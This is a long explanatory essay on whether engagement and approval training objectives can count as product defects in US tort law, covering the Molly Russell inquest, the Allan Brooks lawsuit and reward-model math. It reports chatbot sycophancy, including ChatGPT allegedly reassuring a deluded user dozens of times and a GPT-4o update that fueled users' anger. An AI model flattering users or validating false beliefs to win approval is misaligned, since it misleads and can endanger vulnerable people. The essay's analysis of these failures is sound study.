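# Can a Training Objective Itself Be the Defect That Caused Harm?

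## Training objectives, outputs and product defects

A training objective is the quantity that a company trains or tunes a machine-learning system to maximise. Social media companies commonly build it from user activity, such as clicks, comments and time spent. Chatbot companies build part of it from people's ratings of answers. Lawyers for injured users now argue that choosing the wrong quantity can be a product defect, like a badly designed brake in a car, and that the company should pay for the harm it causes. The argument matters most where no single post or reply explains the injury.

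Molly Russell, aged 14, died in London in November 2017 from an act of self-harm. Malay Mail (2023) reported from the inquest that in her last six months she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* of October 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which she had never requested. He thought it likely that what she saw had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

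The other case concerns an adult, Allan Brooks, a businessman in Ontario with no history of mental illness, who asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, he then spent more than 300 hours in 21 days talking to the chatbot, which assured him that he had invented revolutionary mathematics that could break standard encryption. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot reassured him each time. In one long conversation, an investigator using OpenAI's own safety tools flagged 83% of the chatbot's 200-odd messages as over-validating, though the rate varied between conversations. These are allegations, and the suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Brooks.

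If any one of those posts or replies had been removed, the injury would very probably still have happened. So if the product explains the injury, the explanation is whatever in the product kept making such posts and replies likely.

### What the objective is, and what it is not

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure the computer follows, whereas in machine learning the programmer supplies data and a goal, and the computer searches for a procedure that reaches the goal. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that because a person has to choose the goal before learning can start, someone can always be held legally accountable for it. In one of his examples, the designers of an algorithm that steered patients towards extra care had it predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. Among patients the algorithm treated alike, Black patients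 were sicker than white patients. The software did what its designers had set it to do, and the fault lay in their choice of what to predict.

People often confuse the training objective with other parts of the system, which matters when a court has to decide which part was defective.

| Part | In a feed | In a chatbot | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Clicks, comments, time spent and the like, each with a weight | Accuracy at predicting text, then scores for whole answers, each with a weight | The developer |
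| Training data | Records of what users did with earlier posts | Books, web text, model answers, human ratings | The developer selects it |
| Model | The program that predicts what a user will do | The program that writes the reply | Training produces it |
| System prompt | Usually none | Standing instructions that precede each conversation | The developer, or a company that deploys the model |
| Features | Autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications | Memory of past chats, suggested follow-up questions | Product designers |
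| Output | One post shown to one person | One reply | Nobody, in detail |

The question arises because of the last entry. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The company chose how to weight the die, though not which side came up. On that view, the randomness of a reply is no defence, and the inquiry turns to how the company weighted the die and what it knew or should have known about the rare, bad results.

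A company's business aim also differs from its training objective. A firm may want people to stay longer and pursue that aim with notifications, while ranking its feed by date. A memo urging staff to raise time spent is good evidence of the aim, but establishing that engineers trained the ranking model on time spent requires examining what went into the training.

### Engagement in feeds, approval in chatbots

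When a person opens a social media app, a model estimates how likely that person is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each candidate post. An engagement objective sets how much each of those actions counts. The posts with the highest totals appear first, and the person's response becomes data for the next estimate. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026), in *STRIPED Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms*, describe this loop for judges and stress that small actions can change what it recommends. A pause or a rewatch registers as interest, so a hypothetical teenager who lingers on a diet video may get increasingly restrictive eating content for days. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' association, supported the primer. Companies have a commercial reason to choose an engagement objective, because more time on the app lets them show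 more advertisements and collect more data for targeting them.

*Architectural Wisdom*, a 2026 paper on governing what AI systems optimise, says that an objective that rewards scrolling leaves out the user's long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents and the welfare of people who never use the app. The paper argues that if envy makes people scroll, a system trained to increase scrolling will come to favour content that provokes envy. This can happen without any engineer intending it.

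Chatbots are usually trained in several stages, which *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) sets out. In pretraining, the objective is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Engineers then fine-tune the model on prompts paired with preferred responses. In a further stage, commonly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. To the extent that the scores reflect what people like to read, the chatbot has an approval objective.

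People sometimes like to read things that are untrue or bad for them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) treats it as a way of exploiting an evaluator's biases, most obviously a liking for flattery.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that led it to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main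 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o shows the difference between a system prompt and a training objective. Late on the Sunday, staff rewrote the system prompt, which is text placed in front of a finished model, and this immediately reduced the problem. But the reward signals had changed the model itself, so OpenAI removed their effects by restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

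### Which kind of defect it would be

American courts sort product defects into three kinds. Many now follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 statement of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks, and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe.

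A manufacturing defect affects only the units that deviate from the design, while a design defect affects every unit. This distinction has decided cases. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a pickup truck's rear axle came away from its springs, and the jury found for the driver. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

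A training objective is part of a product's design. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes this point without legal vocabulary, arguing that a system that predicts engagement perfectly and then maximises it has succeeded at its task, whatever else it has done to people. Better engineering towards the same goal may even worsen those effects. A manufacturing-defect claim has no basis in such a case, because the system works as designed.

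Chatbots are slightly less clear-cut, but sycophancy fits the category of design defect better than that of manufacturing defect. A plaintiff could try calling a sycophantic release a manufacturing defect because it departs from OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how the company wants its models to behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the spec's instruction "don't be sycophantic". But every user of the April update got the same model, and its behaviour came from OpenAI's deliberate training choices.

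A failure to warn is a separate complaint, because a company could tell users how its training objective affects them without changing the objective. Brooks's lawyers make both complaints, and a court could accept the one about warnings without ruling against the objective.

The kind of defect also affects how much the company's care matters. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, while under strict liability a seller is liable for harm that a defect caused even if it took every possible care. The seller is still not liable for every injury, since products that work exactly as they should can hurt people, as the law-school text Open Casebook notes. The two rules are similar in design cases. Gabison and Xian observe that judging a design means looking at the alternatives, which resembles asking whether the designer was careful. According to a review on Jotwell,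 a site where law professors discuss legal scholarship, the Third Restatement kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and set a lower, "reasonably safe" standard for other defects. Lawyers also dispute whether software is a product or a service, and negligence is the usual rule for services.

### Three comparisons

Something caused harm if things would have gone better without it, so a finding of causation depends on what "without it" means. Evidence about feeds and chatbots uses three comparisons: the product with no product, a feature turned on with the feature turned off, and the product with a copy trained on a different objective.

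Studies that compare heavy users of an app with non-users, or that ask some users to quit, can suggest that the app as a whole does harm. They cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of notifications, lost sleep or other people's posts. Unless the researchers assign people at random, the studies also cannot separate the app's effect from that of whatever led some people to use it more. Defendants know this, and in a 2026 Los Angeles trial Meta answered a young woman's claim by pointing to her turbulent home life (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*).

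Brooks's lawyers make a similar comparison. When he described his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, it put the chance that they were true at close to zero. The comparison is limited because Gemini differed from ChatGPT in its data, training and instructions, and had not been through three weeks of enthusiastic conversation with him.

Switching off a feature is more precise, and the Los Angeles plaintiff, K.G.M., built her case on features. Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and jurors who had been instructed to disregard the content of posts awarded her $6 million against Meta and Google, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Yet a feed with autoplay switched off still shows posts in the order that the engagement objective produced. Autoplay could harm children even if the company ranked everything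 by date, so proving that it is harmful or harmless would not show whether the ranking is. Costello and colleagues call both ranking and autoplay "design", which serves their purpose of separating design from content but doesn't distinguish a feature from a ranking produced by a training objective, as the question here requires.

Isolating the objective's effect requires changing only the quantity that training maximises and keeping the features, system prompt, starting data and type of model the same. For example, a platform can rank the same pool of posts by a different formula for randomly chosen users, or a chatbot company can train a model twice, with and without the thumbs-up signal. Any difference in the results comes from the objective, apart from chance variation between training runs, which researchers can measure by repeating the runs. The data will later diverge because users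 react to what they see, but this divergence counts as part of the objective's effect because the objective caused it.

OpenAI's rollback resembles such a test but falls short because it reversed every change in the April update at once. The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes together had caused the sycophancy. Georgetown Law similarly says that no single button turns sycophancy on or off. The thumbs-up signal added in April also cannot easily explain what happened to Brooks, because his conversations took place in May and OpenAI says ChatGPT was running the older version again by 2 May. His lawyers say that the rollback did not help him, and they also blame the memory feature and the chatbot's human-like manner. To blame the objective, they would have to show that the older version's reward signals were bad too.

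Comparing objectives is also useful in court because the substitute objective could serve as the reasonable alternative design that the Restatement requires. There is dispute over how small a change to the original objective would suffice. *Functional Misalignment* argues on theoretical grounds that adding terms for goals such as diversity of views to an engagement objective will not achieve those goals, because the feedback loop itself causes the damage. If so, adjusting the objective's weights would not be enough, and the plaintiff would have to propose something closer to a different product.

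### The chain to be proved

A plaintiff who blames the objective needs evidence for four links:

1. Objective: the company trained or tuned the system to maximise a particular quantity, with particular weights.
2. Behaviour: that choice changed what the system showed or wrote, compared with a different objective.
3. Injury: the changed behaviour can cause this kind of harm, and it did cause this person's.
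4. Legal fault: the choice meets a legal test, such as the one for a defective design or the one for negligence.

Strong evidence for one link does not make up for a gap in another. Walker made findings about the injury to Molly Russell and named algorithms as part of the cause, but he made no finding about what they maximised. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is good evidence of what its objective contained, but weaker evidence of what the thumbs-up signal did by itself. The jury in K.G.M.'s case found both injury and fault, but her lawyers had based their argument on product features.

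The company holds most of the evidence for the first two links. Hilbert regards this as a problem of access, not of principle. He says an outsider can test a model's inputs and outputs, but may need the proprietary system itself to tie a harmful reply to one design choice. He proposes that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court should presume a defect unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The company, which has the model, the data and the means to retrain it, would then have to compare the objectives.

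## How optimising for engagement or approval changes behaviour

An engagement objective combines a platform's predictions about each post into a single score, which decides the post's place in the feed:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Take two invented posts, a friend's holiday photo and an angry post about politics, on a platform that counts only likes and comments.

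| | Friend's photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Predicted chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score if a like and a comment each count 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a comment 15 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The last two rows differ only in the weight on comments. The angry post ranks above the photo once a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes. Engineers train the prediction models to be accurate, and an accurate model gives 0.04 whether the comments will be friendly or furious. The weights turn these predictions into a ranking, and a company can change the weights without retraining the models.

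In August 2026, Social Media Today reported the weights in code that X, formerly Twitter, had published: 0.5 points for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for a share by copied link. With those weights for likes and replies, the angry post scores 0.225 and the photo 0.10. But X also subtracts 43 times the predicted chance that the reader taps "not interested", 59 times the chance of a mute and 234 times the chance of a report. If the model gave the angry post a 3-in-1,000 chance of a "not interested" tap and the photo none, the photo would score higher.

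An engagement objective need not favour anger, and knowing that a company ranks by engagement is not enough to predict what its feed will show. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of code that Twitter released in 2023, endorses the code's heavy weight on negative feedback. It also endorses the apparent absence of predictions about passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post, because optimising for pauses promotes material that people gawk at but would never share.

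The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code, platform user Mick reports that the "not interested" penalty rose four times, from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 by early December. Anyone who blames the weights for an injury needs to know which ones were in force when the injured person was using the app.

### When more engagement leaves people worse off

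The ranking formula doesn't show whether the resulting feed is bad for the reader. People who comment on angry posts may enjoy the argument. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of when people engage with content they don't enjoy. It starts with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

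In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If an item appeals to impulse, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If it does not, the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side also decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side, for as long as it still wants more.
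- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which they call "moreishness".

A session then has two stretches. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items the user wants to be there and gains v − W from each. After that come p/(1 − p) items, on average, that the user consumes on impulse alone, losing W on each. Adding the stretches gives:

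expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare would be negative, the user's considered side keeps them off the app, and both quantities are zero. The invented values v = 3 and W = 1 illustrate the problem.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
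| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

A company that records only session length sees the same rise, from 5 items to 9, in both cases, though the user loses 4 units of welfare in one and gains 8 in the other. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, sessions lengthen to 15 items, at which point the user gets nothing from them. Beyond that point the user quits, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly end.

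Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. Content that appeals to impulse may also be more valuable, in which case engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than other available content only if it is more moreish than the content that would serve them best, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second case is a series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

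The platform's operator in this model wants users to be happy but goes wrong by treating what they do as evidence of what they want, so the argument doesn't require proof of greed or malice. The model gives limited support to an injury claim because it assumes that a user's considered side correctly estimates what a visit will be worth and stays away if the answer is negative. On average, then, nobody ends up worse off than without the app. A feed can waste most of the benefit a user might have had, but the model cannot account for a teenager's injury without a further assumption, such as that users misjudge the risk or that addiction changes how they feel when not using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues leave that kind of addiction out of their definition of moreishness.

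### Why training on approval can produce flattery

In RLHF, a penalty limits how far the pursuit of high scores from the reward model can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the probability of each answer to a given prompt ends up as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", because the probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β means the company is optimising hard for reward.

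Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. Before this stage of training, the chatbot flatters the user with probability 0.30 and gives frank advice with probability 0.70. The reward model scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.30 to about 0.76. With a β of 1, the same scores would raise it only to about 0.41.

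A reward gap of 0.5 in favour of a flattering answer can reflect only a mild preference among raters. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.5 therefore corresponds to raters choosing the flattering answer 62% of the time. Training can turn that mild preference into a strong habit in the chatbot.

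Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more likely on a prompt if and only if the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) When optimisation is weak, the condition for sycophancy to rise is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

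Average scores can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimisation, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 95% of the flattering answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. The flattering answers average 0.1, so a developer comparing averages would expect training to reduce flattery. With β at 1, flattery's share of answers does fall, from 0.30 to 0.26. But with β at 0.25 it rises to 0.90, and nearly all of that comes from the few answers that score 2.

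Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. The gap depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, taken only over comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. If raters prefer the flattering answer 55 to 45 in nine of these pairs out of ten but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the reward model will favour correction, even though raters preferred flattery in most pairs. The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so a company cannot remove it by collecting prompts from both sides of a debate.

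Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this, but the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 came from users rating replies to their own prompts.

To see how often the reward gap favours agreement, the researchers took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then optimised for reward in a simple way, by drawing several answers to each prompt from a chatbot and keeping the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the selected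 answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change. It also counts against the claim that approval objectives always produce sycophancy, because the reward favoured the truth on most of these prompts. However, the theorems assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and the prompts were mostly short factual questions, which are very different from three weeks of conversation about a supposed mathematical breakthrough.

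The theory also provides a fix, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap and holds flattery at 0.30. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is the smallest change to the trained chatbot that stops flattery from increasing, but they have not measured how much it would reduce the chatbot's usefulness. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may end up exploiting its mistakes.

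### An objective can state the right goal and still misfire

So far the fault has been rewarding the wrong thing. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that a company can also get worse results by training directly on the right thing. They studied the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, which is the training objective with its sign reversed.

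In one task, Autor and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm, so developers commonly build that judgement into the loss function, here by weighting pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as others. The researchers compared this with training a model without the weights and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Across five runs, the model trained without the weights had a weighted loss 6.96% lower on average. Its final diagnoses were 5.8% better for pneumonia, but on average no better for two of the other lung and heart conditions.

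They explain this by treating the loss function as a set of incentives, much as an economist would treat a pay scheme. During training, the model has to learn to tell the scans apart and to choose what to report about each. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report for a scan with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for a scan with a 50% chance it is 99%. These reports are so similar that learning to distinguish the scans does little to reduce the loss. The weights that encourage the right choice of report therefore also discourage the learning that a good choice depends on.

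Autor and colleagues' result suggests that training a model to treat harm to a child as 99 times worse than a lost click could make it worse at recognising harm. If a plaintiff proposes such an alternative, somebody has to train and test it. Autor and colleagues did not test feeds or chatbots, and their result doesn't show that engagement objectives harm anyone. Feeds may be easier to repair in this respect, since the ranking formula already applies its weights after the predictions, whereas RLHF builds the reward into the chatbot.

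### Data, demand and error as rival explanations

*Architectural Wisdom* argues that a feed will come to favour envy if envy makes people scroll. The argument depends heavily on that condition. We can predict harmful outputs from an objective only if the system can produce them, they score higher than the alternatives, and the company optimises hard enough for the difference to show. If any of these conditions is missing, something else may explain the behaviour equally well.

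One possible cause is the data. The tilting formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Under the conditions of the earlier example, a starting probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.07. If a chatbot flattered in 70% of its replies before approval training and 75% after it, most of the flattery did not come from that training. Similarly, some of the posts in a feed might have reached the user without optimisation for engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that posts also spread through subscriptions and users' networks, and that not every worrying effect of social media involves an algorithm. A teenager who follows accounts about self-harm will see their posts even if the feed is sorted by date. This explanation is weaker for the material that Molly Russell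 never requested.

User demand is harder to separate from the objective, because an engagement objective works by finding demand. Session lengths cannot separate the two, as the example with 9 items showed, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay, or checking whether their satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. If users endorse on reflection what they were shown, the objective has given them what they wanted, and an injury needs some other explanation. On X, the evidence suggests that the feed conflicts with what users want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study finding that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, and *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to tensions within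 engagement itself.

Chatbot users may have similar conflicts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward agreement in the moment, particularly when a correction threatens their identity or status. They present no new data, but if they are right, "users liked it" is a poor defence of an approval objective, because the company chose to count users' approval in the moment and ignore their stated preference for accuracy and honesty.

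Finally, the model's predictions may be wrong. A feed might overestimate the chance of comments on angry posts, or a reward model might score flattery higher than the raters did. The test is whether a more accurate model would behave differently. In the example of the two posts, the angry post would still win by 0.65 to 0.25 even if the predictions were perfect, so the weights are responsible. If better predictions would have put the photo first, the fault is in the predictions, and the company could have fixed it without changing the objective.

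Several of these explanations will often be true at once, and no calculation can divide the blame neatly between them. The tilting formula multiplies the old probability by the reward, so the contribution of each depends on the other.

### What a developer could have foreseen

When lawyers ask whether a harm was foreseeable, they usually mean the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The formulas suit that question fairly well because they can show which kinds of reply training will make more common, though not which reply will mislead a particular user.

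A developer can also check an objective before release. The reward-gap test requires prompts containing false beliefs, some answers that agree and some that correct them, and the company's existing reward model. Shapira and colleagues ran it as outsiders, using public models. A company would have to test at the strength of optimisation it intends to use, because comparing average scores can miss rare high ones. For a feed, engineers can apply the proposed weights to stored predictions and see which posts move up, although this will not show how users and posters later react.

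How much a company should have known depends on the date. The theorems of Shapira and colleagues appeared in 2026, too late for OpenAI to have used them in April 2025. But a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, had already found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the kind of risk it took by adding a signal from users' own clicks, even if it could not have foreseen the size. A company that ran a feed and had only engagement data could have been unable to tell satisfied users from captured ones. That has been a weaker excuse since 2022, when Kleinberg and colleagues set out the problem and described surveys that would help to resolve it.

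*Misaligned by Design* supports the defence on this point. The practice that backfired was standard and looked prudent, so a careful engineer following it before late 2025 would have had little reason to expect a worse model. Some faults in an objective are discovered only after someone trains a model on the alternative, though others follow directly from what the objective rewards.

A company's own adjustments may be the best evidence of what it foresaw. By subtracting 234 points times the chance of a report, X acknowledges that posts can attract engagement and still be unwelcome. According to Mick, the code now also contains labels for posts that fish for replies, described as excluding their predicted replies from ranking, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. Such measures can show that a company recognised a weakness in its objective, but equally that it was trying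 to fix it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) carries the opinion that nobody at X needs to order a political slant if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Even if that is correct, a slant that nobody ordered could still be foreseeable.

This theory can show that flattery or compulsive use was likely to increase, but not that either caused an injury. Whether flattery can bring on a delusion, or a feed can contribute to self-harm, is a medical question that needs its own evidence. The theory does help show which users are at risk. A feed applies the same weights to everyone but predicts each person's actions separately, so the people most strongly drawn to harmful material will tend to receive the most of it. The company's models have already estimated how each user will respond, so its engineers can look up the users with the highest estimates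 instead of having to imagine them in advance.

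## Whether an objective can meet the legal tests for a defective design

A company can foresee that its training objective will hurt some users and still not be liable. Liability depends on a legal test for defective design, and American courts use several. The tests differ in what the injured person must prove and in whether the company must prove anything. A hypothetical case makes them easier to compare.

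A short-video app accepts anyone aged 13 or over. It ranks videos by the minutes a user will probably watch, plus five times the predicted chance that the user returns the next day. Last year its engineers tried a second formula on randomly chosen users, which subtracted points for videos that people would probably say in a survey they regretted watching. Teenagers' total viewing fell by 3%, and viewing of extreme dieting videos fell by 40% among the teenagers who had been watching the most of them. The company kept the first formula. A 15-year-old then spent eight months watching dieting videos on the app and developed an eating disorder, and her lawyers blame the formula. Besides proving that the formula was defective, they would have to prove under every test that it injured her.

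### Product or service

Strict liability for a defective design applies only to products. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article on California law, the Restatement's definition can also cover intangible things such as electricity and software if people obtain and use them in much the same way as tangible goods.

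Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court took the same view of a formula that estimated the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites both decisions to explain why people who sue over software often end up claiming negligence instead. *Rodgers* could hurt the 15-year-old's case because a ranking formula also only produces scores. But a judge reads a risk score and then makes a decision, whereas the app acts on its own scores and plays the next video.

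Judges in social media cases disagree about whether platforms are products. According to SCOCAblog, the California judge in K.G.M.'s case dismissed her product claims before trial, holding that platforms are services because they are intangible. In *Neville v. Snap*, the plaintiffs blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other users. A different California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. The federal judge in the parallel social media litigation declined to classify whole platforms and considered each function separately.

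The law on chatbots is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed after distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its replies. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Considering each function separately suits a claim about an objective, because the lawyers can point to the ranking formula without showing that the entire app is a product. The company's best answer is that if no two people see the same feed, the feed looks like a service tailored to each customer. SCOCAblog replies that this confuses the output with the product, because the personalising software is the same for everyone. That seems right for the invented app, which shows each user different videos but uses a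 formula that multiplies everyone's chance of returning by five.

### Applying the tests

If a training objective counts as part of a product, up to three tests for defective design are available, depending on the state. Otherwise, the plaintiff can still claim negligence.

| Test | What the plaintiff must prove | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and this caused the injury | Nothing |
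| California's risk-benefit test | The design caused the injury | The design's benefits outweigh its risks |
| Third Restatement, section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, the product was not reasonably safe without it, and this caused the injury | Nothing |
| Negligent design | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Nothing |

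The consumer expectations test looks the easiest to meet, because no parent expects a video app to make a child ill, and the plaintiff's lawyers could show jurors the company's advertising and age rating. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which concerned a wheel that collapsed in a collision, the California Supreme Court reserved this test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. People have no such experience of how much weight a formula gives to users returning the next day. Jurors might still find the feed as a whole less safe than users expect, but they could do so because of autoplay or notifications, so their finding wouldn't identify the formula as the defect. Publicity may also hurt the plaintiff's case, because consumers who have read for years that such apps are addictive may no longer expect them to be safe.

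California's other test, which its courts call risk-benefit and many others call risk-utility, comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A man had jumped from an unstable loader on a sloping building site and been hit by falling lumber. The California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on manufacturers partly because they hold most of the technical evidence. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. Hilbert's proposal that courts should presume a defect unless the company shows otherwise is therefore less radical in California than it may sound.

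Under *Barker*, the 15-year-old's lawyers would still have to prove what the formula did. They would need the engineers' experiment, or something like it, to show that she would have seen fewer dieting videos under a different formula. The company would then have to justify its formula. It would probably argue that minutes watched and return visits measure what users value. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) observes that designers often assume the quantity they maximise rises and falls with users' welfare. But the company has surveys in which users said they regretted some of what the formula had chosen for them.

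The comparison is between the two formulas, so any benefit both would provide cancels out. Suppose the 3% fall in viewing would cost the company $6 million a year in advertising, and experts think the second formula would prevent 60 serious eating disorders a year. Preventing each case would cost $100,000, which many jurors would think cheap. If the experts could defend an estimate of only six cases, each would cost $1 million to prevent, and the company's position would be much stronger. The medical evidence on how many people the formula injures could therefore decide the case.

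Under section 2(b), the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff, who has to put forward the alternative design. The engineers' experiment would be close to ideal evidence, because the second formula had worked on real users before the girl became ill. Without it, her lawyers could rely on an expert, because under a comment to section 2(b) a plaintiff doesn't need a prototype if expert testimony shows that the company could practically have adopted the alternative. That rule may be too generous for training objectives, because Autor and colleagues' X-ray models got worse after a change to the objective that looked sensible on paper.

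The same comment allows jurors to consider how an alternative design would affect production costs, but not how liability would reduce a company's earnings. Advertising revenue lost to a safer design is not clearly either one, so lawyers could reasonably argue that the $6 million should count in full or hardly at all.

Technical papers disagree about whether changing the weights is a workable alternative. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models a recommender that influences opinions in a network and whose objective has separate weights on engagement, polarisation and several other terms. If the weight on engagement is too large relative to the terms that restrain it, the policy that scores best can let opinions drift without limit. Keeping the weights within certain bounds prevents this, so in that model choosing them carefully is a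 safeguard. This conflicts with the argument in *Functional Misalignment* against adding terms to an engagement objective, though both arguments are theoretical.

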